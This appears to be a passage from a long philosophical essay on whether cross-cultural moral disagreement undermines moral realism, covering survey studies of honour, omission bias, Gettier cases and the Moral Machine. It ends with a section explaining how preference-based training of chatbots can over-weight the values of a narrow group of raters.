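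The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Fitzpatrick reports that the philosopher Brian Leiter, as well as Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, doubted that it shows a disagreement about whether violence is *permissible*. Southerners might only be more willing to forgive it. This doubt is reasonable in the case of the employers, who could feel sorry for a man who killed by accident and still think he should have walked away. The survey question about justification is harder to explain this way, but it may only show that the two groups require different degrees of provocation before they consider violence justified.

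Different circumstances may also explain more than Doris and Plakias allow. If a Southern man who ignores an insult loses his neighbours' respect and a Northern man does not, both groups could share the principle that people may defend their standing when it is really in danger. Researchers could test this by telling survey respondents that nobody else will ever hear of the insult. If Southerners and Northerners still answered differently, that would be stronger evidence that their principles differ.

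#### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias also use an unpublished study by Peng and others of Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent. The students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. A riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish somebody at once, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right.

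The researchers also asked whether the innocent man would suffer and how much pain the riots would have caused. The two groups gave similar answers, so differing beliefs about these facts cannot explain the result. None of the students stood to gain from either answer.

But the Chinese students also tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they thought he had been wronged. Fitzpatrick infers that both groups value individual liberty and social harmony but disagree about which matters more in this case. He considers disagreement about how to apply shared values less troubling for realists than disagreement about the values themselves. He may be right, but a realist still has to explain why the two groups would come to agree about whether to frame an innocent man.

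#### Would the disagreement survive reflection?

Fitzpatrick's main reply to Doris and Plakias is that surveys may mostly record moral judgements that people have not examined. Most everyday moral judgements are fast, automatic reactions that people often cannot explain. In one well-known line of research, people condemned consensual incest between siblings but could not name a principle that made it wrong. If people absorb such reactions from those around them, the reactions will naturally differ between societies.

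Many realists think moral inquiry begins with these judgements and then revises them. In the method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Neither the Southerners nor the students had gone through this process. Fitzpatrick concludes only that Doris and Plakias have more work to do, not that the cross-cultural evidence is harmless to realism.

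This reply is a problem for realists because philosophers describe reflective equilibrium so loosely that it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. A realist could go on attributing each new disagreement to a lack of reflection. Leiter points instead to philosophers, who have reflected more than most people and still disagree about what makes an act right. Derek Parfit had already suggested in 1984 that it is too early to draw conclusions from such disagreement, because secular moral philosophy is young and philosophers may yet agree.

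Researchers could at least test how reflection changes moral disagreement between two societies by interviewing people in both, letting them discuss the strongest objections to their views, and interviewing them again some weeks later. If the disagreement shrank, that would favour the realists. If it stayed the same, that would not prove it was permanent, but it would weaken the argument that reflection would reduce it.

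#### Offers in economic games

Machery, Kelly and Stich, in *Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity*, see another clear case of basic disagreement in the Ultimatum Game, because people in different small-scale societies made such different offers. The offers are weaker evidence than the studies of honour, because people may keep most of the money without thinking that doing so is fair.

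Players may also have understood the game differently. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt in groups, made generous offers and may have seen the money as belonging to both players. The Tsimane, who mostly farm on their own, may have seen it as the first player's property. If so, both peoples could agree that people should share joint property but need not share private property.

### Acts and omissions among rural Maya

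Fraser and Hauser (2010) thought a better test would be to look at the distinctions people use in moral judgement, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. People in industrialized countries usually judge a harmful act worse than a failure to act that has the same result, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. *The Psychologist* compares a doctor who kills a patient with a lethal dose to one who withholds a life-saving drug.

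Fraser and Hauser relied on an experiment Hauser had conducted with Linda Abarbanell in a rural Maya community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico. In one pair of stories, a truck is about to hit five people. A bystander either calls a man into its path, so that his body saves the five, or says nothing as the man walks into its path. The villagers judged the two about equally bad. They did distinguish between harming someone as a means and as a side effect, so they were not giving every story the same rating.

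Abarbanell and Hauser also checked whether the villagers had understood the stories and the rating scale. The villagers agreed that someone who acts does more to cause a death than someone who stays silent, but they did not treat this as a moral difference. A less rural Maya comparison group with more schooling did show omission bias. The Maya therefore differ among themselves, as Moody-Adams would have expected, so the disagreement is not between "the Maya" and "the West".

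Winking and Koster used similar stories with Mayangna and Miskito villagers in Nicaragua. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), the villagers rated calling the man 3.58 on average and staying silent 3.51. In a version with stampeding cattle, the averages were 3.68 and 3.53. Each story received about 60 ratings, so the margin of error for these differences is roughly a third of a point. A large omission bias is therefore unlikely, but the study cannot rule out a small one.

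This second result makes it less likely that the Maya finding was a fluke. The two groups of villagers also disagreed with each other, as the Nicaraguans considered both choices fairly good and the Maya considered both bad.

Abarbanell and Hauser's own explanation is a problem for how Fraser and Hauser use the study. In earlier research by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, omission bias disappeared when the people in a story were friends. Abarbanell and Hauser suggested that the villagers, who live among people they know, imagined the characters as similarly close. If so, the Maya and Western participants might share the principle that letting a friend die is as bad as killing him, and differ only in whom they imagined on the road. Researchers would need to test this before calling the disagreement basic, for example by describing the men as strangers in one version of the story and as cousins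 in another.

If the difference remained, realists could still call one side mistaken. The term "omission bias" implies that the Western participants are wrong to distinguish harmful acts from harmful omissions. Many philosophers agree that this distinction has no moral importance in itself, but many others defend it. A realist who treats it as an error needs a moral argument, because the experiment only shows who draws the distinction.

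The study of intentions in ten societies may also show a basic disagreement, though Sperber's doubts about how people understood its stories apply here too. These cases show that the simplest explanations, such as ignorance of the facts, often fail when researchers test them, but none clearly shows a disagreement that would remain after every correction.

### Agreement needs an explanation too

Moral realists sometimes appeal to agreement instead, arguing that when people who reason separately reach the same answer, they may have discovered a fact. For example, almost everyone now condemns slavery, and versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones.

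Agreement between societies is a sign of truth only if they reached it independently. Related societies may have inherited a rule from common ancestors, which is Galton's problem again. Others may have acquired it through trade, missionaries or conquest. Support for human rights in international treaties is weak evidence of separate discovery, because the governments negotiated the texts together. Fitzpatrick notes that if one culture came to dominate the rest, the resulting agreement would not be a sign of truth.

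Even independent agreement between societies can come from a shared bias. If people everywhere give less weight to the suffering of outsiders, the most likely reason is that humans favour their own group, not that outsiders matter less. Many unconnected societies once accepted slavery, and few moral realists would count that as evidence that slavery was right. Other shared rules may reflect shared needs, since a group whose members never returned favours would probably not last long. Such rules could be useful to every society whether or not moral facts exist.

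Translation can also create some of the agreement that researchers find. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a translator has to assume that foreign speakers are right about most things. If they seem to have hundreds of false beliefs about trees, the translator has probably misidentified their word for "tree". Davidson thought the same applies to moral words, and that societies therefore cannot disagree very deeply about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a possible reply: moral words could be more like "amusing", which people can apply to very different things without any mistake in translation. This method of translation can also mislead researchers, because a translator who accepts a word as meaning "wrong" only if people use it for theft and murder has guaranteed the finding that they condemn theft and murder.

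General words can hide disagreement as well. Warriors and pacifists may both admire courage, but a pacifist might find it in a man who refuses to fight. A study that records only whether a society values courage will count this as agreement.

In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that moral agreement, which realists cite as evidence for their view, counts against it. If moral facts were independent of human minds, he argues, people should disagree about them a great deal, but they disagree rather little. Mackie's followers instead treat widespread disagreement as evidence against realism, and the two arguments cannot both succeed against the same version of it. Someone who initially gives realism a 50% chance, and would lower this to 40% on finding widespread disagreement, must raise it above 50% on finding little disagreement, because the probability-weighted average of the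 two possible estimates must equal the original 50%.

An opponent of realism could avoid this by saying that realism predicts a moderate amount of disagreement, so either a lot or very little would count against it. Someone would then have to specify how much is moderate, which realists and their critics seldom do.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

Even a proven case of basic disagreement would leave open what follows from it. Discussions of "moral relativism" often combine three separate claims.

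Some moral rules vary between societies, but *descriptive relativism* makes a much stronger empirical claim: that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more important than their agreements. The records of 60 societies count against the most extreme forms of this claim, but they provide little evidence of how societies rank shared rules or whom the rules protect.

*Metaethical relativism* is one form of the view that no moral code is true for everyone. It holds that "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society's standards and false relative to another's. This differs from the claim that polygamy does harm in one society and good in another, which a moral realist could accept.

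Descriptive relativism (the view that societies disagree about morality) does not imply metaethical relativism (the view that moral truth varies between societies), since one of two societies that disagree may be mistaken. Someone who rejects moral realism need not be a relativist either. Mackie, who rejected both, thought that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values, and that all these claims are false because no such values exist. Some philosophers hold instead that moral judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Others hold that moral truths exist but nobody can know them.

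Relativists also disagree about what moral judgements are relative to, and how much moral codes can vary:

| Philosopher | What moral judgements depend on | Limits on variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert Harman | An implicit agreement among a group of people | A judgement about what someone ought to do applies only to those who share the agreement |
| Jesse Prinz | The feelings of the person who judges | As wide as the variation in people's feelings |
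| David Velleman | The ways a community makes actions understandable to its members | Communities deal with the same basic themes, but in incompatible ways |
| David Wong | A society's own code, within certain limits | Every acceptable code must support cooperation and let individuals flourish |
| David Copp | The code a society would rationally choose, given its needs and values | Small, because all societies have the same basic needs |

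Wong's and Copp's theories fit the comparative evidence best, because they predict that moral codes share a core and differ beyond it. But a realist who thinks that people have discovered only the most basic moral truths would expect much the same pattern, so the evidence does not show which view is correct.

Most relativist views need a way to decide which group's standards count. A woman's religion may forbid abortion while most people in her country accept it, and she belongs to both groups. If majority opinion settled what is right, a reformer who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it would have been wrong by definition. Relativists can answer that the deepest principles of a moral code may condemn a practice that most people accept. But then they have to say which principles are deepest, and people in the society may disagree about that too.

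Ordinary people do not consistently side with realists or relativists. Researchers have described two people who disagree about a moral question and asked participants whether both could be right. Participants were more likely to say that only one could be right when the disagreement was about robbery than when it was about abortion, and less likely to say so when the two people came from very different cultures. The claim that realism matches common sense therefore has only mixed support.

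The claim that we should tolerate other moral codes is a normative claim about how to treat people we disagree with. Tolerating them usually means not interfering with them, and we can do that while thinking they are wrong. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) describes a stronger doctrine, *normative relativism*, which forbids even judging people who live by another morality.

In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. This kind of relativism does not by itself justify tolerance, though many people have thought it does. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, "people should be tolerant" may be false in a society whose standards favour conquest. A moral realist, by contrast, can hold that tolerance is right everywhere.

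Relativism can support tolerance when combined with another moral principle. Wong once proposed that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them if those others were rational and well informed. If two societies have different basic standards, such a justification will often be impossible, so the principle forbids more interference than it would if realism were true. But the principle is itself a moral claim, and a society that rejects it has no reason to accept the conclusion.

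Some surveys have found that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant. This psychological association may only mean that tolerant people find relativism attractive.

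## Whether comparative data can do better than philosophical argument

Whether or not moral realism is true, people have to decide which moral views to act on. They can consult surveys and ethnographies or philosophical argument. The better choice depends on whether they want to know what people value or what is worth valuing.

Comparative data are better suited than philosophical argument to describing what people value. A philosopher who writes that "we" consider harmful acts worse than harmful omissions makes a claim about a population, and such a claim can generalize poorly. The Maya villagers judged the two about equally bad, and the philosopher would not have learned this by thinking harder about the cases.

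Philosophers dispute whether data can also help to show what is worth valuing. Moral arguments start from judgements that somebody finds convincing, so it seems to matter whether other people share them. But many people can share a mistaken judgement, so counting them does not show whether it is correct.

### Whose intuitions philosophers use

Philosophers often test theories against *intuitions*, which are judgements about cases that seem right before anyone has argued for them. A common objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, is that it would allow the authorities to frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. This objection persuades only readers who think framing him would be wrong, and the Chinese students who read about such a case tended to think it was right.

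Some early evidence that philosophical intuitions vary with culture came from questions about knowledge. Suppose Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Someone has stolen the Buick, and Jill now drives a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is reasonable, but it is true only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, and most say that Bob does not *know* that Jill drives an American car. In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that most Western students at an American university agreed, while most students of East Asian background said that Bob did know.

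Later studies failed to reproduce this difference. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States refused to count some reasonable, true beliefs as knowledge, and suggested that this judgement may have an innate basis.

Knobe argues in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that most philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. An earlier paper by Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, answered with a list of 100 studies that had found differences by culture, gender, age, personality or other traits. They left out several results from 2001 that they accept did not replicate. Their total of more than 40 million participants is misleading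 because it counts every decision on the Moral Machine website as a person. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

Neither list shows how common such differences are, because each side collected studies that supported its own view. Counting studies also hides the size of the differences. With 1,000 people in each of two countries, a gap of about 4.4 percentage points is statistically significant, so a study can report a cultural difference even when the two populations give nearly the same answers.

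Knobe replies that many of the 100 studies found a shared pattern as well as a difference. In one, researchers asked whether a leader had intentionally caused a side effect that he knew about but did not care about. Americans usually say yes if the effect was harmful and no if it was helpful. People in some societies showed the reverse pattern. But participants in Samoa and Vanuatu had heard about a high chief, and the Americans about the head of a company. When the researchers replaced the chief with a commoner, Samoans and ni-Vanuatu were much less inclined to call the helpful effect intentional. The original difference probably came from respect for chiefs, and people's ideas of intention may be much the same across societies.

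This evidence of stability is fairly convincing for knowledge and intention but less so for morality. Knobe suggests that people may share intuitions on topics they rarely discuss, whereas parents openly teach their children about right and wrong. Culture would then have more influence on moral intuitions. Several moral studies on the list of 100 found differences, including those with Maya and Nicaraguan villagers.

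How much such differences matter depends on the argument. In 42 countries, people were more willing to divert a trolley than to push a man in front of it, though their overall willingness varied. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) notes that thought experiments are often useful because of such contrasts between cases. A philosopher who asks what explains this contrast starts from a response that is widely shared, at least among internet users. But about half of the respondents would have pushed the man, so a philosopher who simply assumes that pushing him is wrong relies on a judgment that many people don't share.

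#### Philosophers as an unusual population

Stich and Machery's best evidence is about philosophers themselves. They describe two studies, one with 75 philosophers and the other with 129, in which the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman presented problems about knowledge to academics and members of the public. In both, the philosophers' answers differed dramatically from those of other academics and the public. Knobe concedes that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's.

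Training may have made philosophers better judges or taught them to agree with their teachers. Paulo and colleagues cite research in which no level of philosophical expertise made moral judgements less sensitive to the order or wording of the cases. Knobe argues that intuitions are fairly stable across situations anyway, which would make this lack of special expertise less worrying. Philosophers may still be better than other people at finding contradictions and hidden premises, even if their first reactions to a case are no more reliable.

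Philosophers' intuitions about knowledge may be less unusual than they look. Many philosophers think that people are less willing to say someone "knows" something when a mistake would be costly, but a study in 19 countries found almost no such effect. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) extends this research to 17 populations in 11 countries, including indigenous peoples. It again found no effect when participants judged whether a person with a fixed amount of evidence knew something, but the effect appeared across cultures when participants judged how much evidence the person would need in order to know it.

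Machery has also led the Geography of Philosophy Project, which asks people what they count as knowledge or wisdom. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*, the project's teams worked in Eastern Europe, Ecuador, India, Japan, Morocco, Peru, South Africa and South Korea. Similar research on moral thought experiments could show philosophers which premises need more defence than they usually get. A premise that most people reject may still be true, but philosophers can no longer treat it as obvious.

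### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740, the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality tend to move without explanation from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be. An argument from survey data can make the same move:

1. People in almost every society think that theft is wrong.
2. Therefore, theft is wrong.

Even if people in almost every society think an act is wrong, it does not follow that the act is wrong. It would follow if we added a premise such as "whatever people in almost every society think wrong is wrong", but that is a normative claim. No survey can establish it, because even 90% agreement with it would only be one more fact about what people think.

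This gap does not by itself favour philosophical argument, because philosophers need normative premises too. Someone who argues that theft is wrong because it causes suffering assumes that causing suffering is wrong. A philosopher defending that assumption will eventually appeal to something that just seems right, and a comparative researcher can fairly ask who shares that intuition.

Data can also undermine a moral argument by refuting one of its factual premises. If someone defends strict punishment for adultery by claiming that no society can survive without it, one society that has lasted without it disproves the claim. Data may also matter because of the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no population has ever cared equally about strangers and its own children, a moral code that requires this may be too demanding. That principle may itself be disputed, since Stich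 and Machery list a study of inability and obligation among those in which most participants seem to disagree with many philosophers.

The authority of comparative data therefore depends on which normative premise connects them to a moral conclusion:

| Normative premise | What data could then show |
|---|---|
| A rule is right for a society if most of its members accept it | Which rules are right in that society |
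| Public rules should be acceptable to the people who live under them | Which rules fail this requirement |
| Agreement among people who reasoned carefully and separately is evidence of truth | How strong the evidence for a rule is |
| A moral code should help people to cooperate and live well | Which codes do this |

Survey results matter most if the first premise is true, but then a reformer who opposes the prevailing moral view can't be right. Paulo and colleagues note that public preferences have a clearer moral role if metaethical relativism is true.

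### Slavery and the subjection of women

Many societies have accepted slavery, and most have denied women rights that men had. A survey of free men in ancient Athens would probably have found wide support for both practices. Anyone who took common opinion as proof of what is right would have had to endorse both.

Such a survey would have excluded the people with most reason to object. Suppose that 40% of a city's adults are enslaved, and that 90% of free adults but only 10% of enslaved ones accept slavery. Support among all adults is

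0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

A better sample makes the majority in favor of slavery smaller, but it is still a majority. The sample also shows that the people harmed by slavery reject it, which is more informative than the average view. But an argument against slavery based on that finding needs a further moral premise, for example that nobody may impose such harm on others for their own benefit.

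Separate figures would not expose every injustice, because people sometimes accept rules that harm them, especially if they have never seen an alternative. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody could know the nature of the sexes while people had seen them only in their present relation to each other. This is partly a complaint about sampling, since a researcher cannot learn from societies that have never tried equality how people would live under it.

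Philosophers did not reliably do better. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and many later philosophers defended the subordination of women. The philosopher John Harris compares polling people about morality to polling them about whether the world is flat. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong, but so can individuals, including moral philosophers.

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that helps explain when a majority deserves trust. Suppose that 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A larger sample makes the result more predictable, but we cannot tell from the votes alone whether people tend towards the right answer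 or the wrong one.

Written and spoken codes also often record the views of the powerful. Rulers and priests issued many ancient laws, and an ethnographer may learn a society's rules mainly from its leaders. Researchers today can correct for this by drawing a random sample, interviewing people in private and reporting the answers of women and poor people separately. The philosophical canon is also largely the work of privileged men, and researchers can't correct for that by interviewing other people from the periods when it was written.

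Argument has a clearer advantage when it gives people good reasons to change their minds. Someone may drop a rule after learning that it depends on a false belief, or after realizing that they would not accept it in another person's position. A single survey cannot detect such changes. Researchers can question people again after a discussion, but participants may have given in to a confident speaker. To check, researchers could give some groups a sound argument and others an equally eloquent argument with a known error. If both arguments changed as many minds, the change would be poor evidence for the new view. Someone would still have to judge which argument was sound, which cannot be done by counting responses.

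Greater reflection is not a sure guide either. Knobe cites evidence that people who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several. These people may have overcome a misleading first reaction, or they may just find arithmetic more persuasive than others do.

### The Moral Machine as a guide for driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website where volunteers chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill, shows how survey data might influence a public rule. Awad and colleagues compared the results with guidelines that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The volunteers and the commission both put human life above animal life. The volunteers strongly favoured sacrificing a few people to save more, while the commission left open whether cars could do this. The volunteers also strongly preferred to spare the young, but the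 commission prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age.

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that policy experts, not referendums, should regulate the moral choices programmed into cars. The experts can use public preferences to break a tie, or reject them and prepare to explain why. On this view, public preferences would not oblige Germany to change its rule on age. The Moral Machine's responses are also not enough on their own to guide the programming of cars, according to the paper.

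Their reason for consulting the public is mostly practical. Awad and colleagues point out that even if all ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if people disliked it so much that they refused to use the cars. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Driverless cars would prevent many deaths.
2. People will reject the cars if they find the rules unacceptable.
3. Governments ought to prevent deaths where they can.
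4. Governments therefore have a reason to choose rules that people accept.

The third step is a normative premise, so this argument does not derive an "ought" from survey results alone. But it gives prejudices as much weight as sound judgements, because either could stop people from using the cars. If enough buyers wanted cars to spare their own ethnic group, governments would have some reason to allow it. The Moral Machine left out race and nationality, a moral decision that the researchers had to make before they had any data. Lazar and Klein (2018) agree with that decision in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*.

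#### What the choices leave out

Lazar and Klein, whose article also appeared in The Conversation, object that an online quiz records what people think before they have used their judgement. They add that real cars deal with risks, while the Moral Machine included only scenarios in which someone was certain to die. Suppose a car must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner, and that the child's life counts *w* times as much as the pensioner's. The expected losses are 0.1 × *w* and 0.5, so the car should protect the child only if *w* is greater than 5. Researchers cannot work out *w* from the Moral Machine responses, because someone who values the child's life slightly more and someone who values it ten times as much would both spare the child when one of the two is certain to die.

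Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not solve this problem, and they give an example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, so the public's preference for saving more people gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The website also gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice created much of the apparent support for treating lives unequally. Paulo and colleagues describe their results. In the first study, with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 96.1% of those who had only two options preferred to save children over elderly people. When people could also choose equal treatment, 77.3%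 did so, but that option was the only one that did not mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, corrected the wording:

| Choice | Save the first group | Treat both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer people | 81.6% | 17.9% |

With better wording, most participants agreed with the German commission about age and still wanted cars to save more lives.

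The Moral Machine's designers replied that visitors could adjust a summary of their preferences with sliders, and that the strong preferences survived. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have wanted to stay consistent with the choices they had just made. They also point out that "equal treatment" could mean either ignoring people's characteristics or choosing at random. A random choice between one person and five would kill the five half the time, which few participants are likely to have wanted.

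#### Preferences and justifications

Lazar and Klein's most important objection, which would apply even to perfect data, is that a majority's preference does not justify a choice. A driver who hit a pensioner, for example, could not justify it by saying that most people would have done the same. Lazar and Klein argue that citizens should settle moral disagreements democratically, by debating and giving one another reasons, instead of adding up preferences. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, also oppose using the experiment to make policy.

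Lazar and Klein are right that a majority's preference is not a justification. But democratic decisions can also be unfair to a minority. Paulo and colleagues imagine a vote on whether cars should spare the old or the young, in a population that is 70% elderly. Survey data could at least show that opinions differed by age, so citizens would know to ask whether self-interest explained the result.

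The two sides also disagree less than their arguments suggest, because Awad and colleagues hope their work will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations. A reasonable use of the data is to predict which rules will need the most explanation, and where. For example, Awad and colleagues expect a rule that favours pedestrians who cross legally to be more acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore than in the United States, Sweden or Britain. Even predictions like this would need confirmation from representative samples.

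### Wide reflective equilibrium

Philosophers can combine comparative data with argument through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *Wide reflective equilibrium*, which Norman Daniels set out in 1979, adds rival moral views, the arguments for them, and relevant theories about people and societies. Someone who opposes arranged marriage, for example, would have to consider the best arguments for it and the evidence on how such marriages turn out, and might then revise either their opposition or the principle behind it.

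This method needs a sample with a wide range of moral views more than it needs a representative one, because the strength of an objection does not depend on how many people hold it. Researchers should therefore seek out people with first-hand experience of a practice, including those it disadvantages, and record their reasons as well as their ratings. A version of the method that gives weight to how many people hold a view would also need a representative sample.

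The main danger is in deciding which judgements to keep. Discarding those made in anger or from self-interest is sensible, but a secular philosopher might also dismiss every judgement about purity as mere disgust, and so remove much of what a wider sample had added. People who start with different judgements may also reach different conclusions. One test is to give groups from several traditions the same information, let them reason separately and compare their conclusions.

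### Convergence as evidence

Agreement between such groups could be evidence for their conclusion, if there is a correct answer to find. Suppose that a tradition has an 80% chance of accepting a moral rule if the rule is correct and a 40% chance if it is not. Each independent tradition that accepts the rule doubles the odds that the rule is correct. Five such traditions would multiply the odds by 32, raising a 50% chance that the rule is correct to about 97%.

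If all five took the rule from the same source, they would count as one tradition, and the chance would rise only to 67%. If some human bias gave every tradition an 80% chance of accepting the rule whether or not it was correct, their agreement would be no evidence for the rule.

Gettier cases illustrate both the appeal of this reasoning and its main difficulty. In the eighth century, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to it and happens to find water there under a rock. Dharmottara denied that the traveller had known there was water. Western philosophers made the same kind of judgement more than a thousand years later, apparently without having read him, so the judgement is probably not just a product of their training.

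But if the judgement is innate, as Machery and colleagues suggest, the Indian and Western traditions do not provide fully independent evidence. This is Galton's problem applied to the whole species, because all humans share an evolutionary history. Knobe notes that philosophers could draw opposite conclusions from innateness. Some might trust an innate intuition as a guide to a concept that everyone shares, while others might distrust it as a by-product of a mental mechanism that exists for another purpose.

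A sample for testing moral convergence should consist of traditions that had little contact. Judaism, Christianity and Islam share too much history to count as three independent cases. Researchers should choose the traditions before looking at what each concluded, and should not leave out those that rejected the rule being tested. They also need each tradition's reasons, because two traditions may forbid the same act on unrelated grounds. Agreement would be most impressive on rules that run against people's interests, such as a duty to protect strangers. Family feeling can explain why people everywhere think they should help their relatives, but it cannot so easily explain a duty to strangers.

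### Wong's limits on moral codes

David Wong's theory relies less on agreement. He holds that moral codes exist partly to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits which codes can do this. People have their own interests and expect others to return their help, so a code that required endless one-sided sacrifice would probably fail. Several codes could still be adequate, because societies can give different priority to the same values.

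Wong also requires that people be able to justify a moral code to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A defence of slavery that relied on false claims about the abilities of enslaved people would fail this requirement, no matter how many people accepted it.

Data can contribute a great deal to this approach, since whether a moral code helps people cooperate is largely a factual question. But the approach still starts from a normative assumption. A religious critic could answer that the purpose of morality is to obey God, and people with different values will disagree about what makes a life worthwhile.

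To apply Wong's theory, researchers would need evidence about outcomes as well as opinions, such as how often disputes become violent, how the worst-off people live and whether people leave when they can. They would also need to study moral codes that failed. The seven cooperative rules that Curry and colleagues found in ethnographic records fit the theory well, but those records only describe societies that lasted long enough for someone to write about them.

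Suppose 100 groups had a rule about returning favours and 60 of them survived, while 20 groups lacked the rule and 12 survived. The rule made no difference, because 60% of the groups survived in either case. But a researcher who looked only at the survivors would find that 83% have the rule, and might conclude that it helps groups to last.

Communes and religious settlements may provide better evidence, because many left written rules and historians often know when they broke up. But their members usually chose to join, so a code that worked for them might not work in a society that people are born into.

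## How AI systems learn values from a narrow set of people

Companies that build chatbots also have to decide whose moral judgements to collect and how to combine them. In *value learning*, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, ratings or writing. A chatbot's advice about divorce or ageing parents depends partly on whose values its developers collected, and developers can end up relying on a narrow population at several stages.

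Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it English text from the internet. People who cannot read or write contribute almost nothing to this text. Developers then pay raters to compare the model's answers. The records of which answers raters judged better are called *preference data*. Raters often follow written instructions about what makes an answer good. Hiring more raters in India may change little if the instructions are that advice on arranged marriage should stress individual choice. Some companies also train models to follow written principles, which reflect the views of whoever wrote them.

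Some early proposals for value learning relied on people being similar. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes matched. Yudkowsky has argued that evolution gave all humans the same basic psychological machinery, which would make agreement more likely. In 2018, Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron traced human values to human reasoning, thousands of years of culture and emotions we share with other mammals, and called on researchers to replicate the key findings about the psychology and neuroscience of values.

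Even if people shared the same emotions, they would still disagree about many moral questions, such as whether family or the wider group comes first. People who ask a chatbot for advice often face this kind of conflict, so it matters whose priorities the chatbot has learned.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference training gives every answer a number called a *reward*, written *r*. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to raters' choices. The chance that a rater prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

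P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))).

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Developers choose the rewards that best predict the raters' choices and then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards.

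Suppose a young woman asks whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. Answer *x* tells her to follow her own plans, and answer *y* tells her to put her parents first. Raters in group A prefer *x* 80% of the time, and raters in group B prefer it 20% of the time. If 90% of the raters come from group A, the pooled rate is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

The reward gap that predicts this rate is ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05.

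| Raters | Share of choices for *x* | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All from A | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 74% | 1.05 |
| Half from each | 50% | 0 |
| All from B | 20% | −1.39 |

Training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. A common method rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers but penalizes it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If only two answers are possible, the best solution is

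new odds of *x* = old odds of *x* × e^(gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot began by giving each answer half the time. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.05 raises the share of *x* to about 89%. With β at 0.1, the odds become more than 30,000 to 1, so users would practically never see the answer that a quarter of the raters' choices favoured.

Drawing equal numbers of raters from the two groups removes the tilt towards A, but the resulting gap of zero doesn't show that the groups disagree. The gap would also be zero if every rater were indifferent, whereas here most people in each group have a clear preference. A gap of zero also leaves the chatbot's earlier behaviour unchanged, so if training on mostly Western text had made it choose *x* nine times in ten, it would still do so.

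#### An unintended voting rule

When there are more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how training combines raters' opinions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a single reward function to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each answer by the average rate at which raters prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes plentiful data and randomly chosen pairs of answers.

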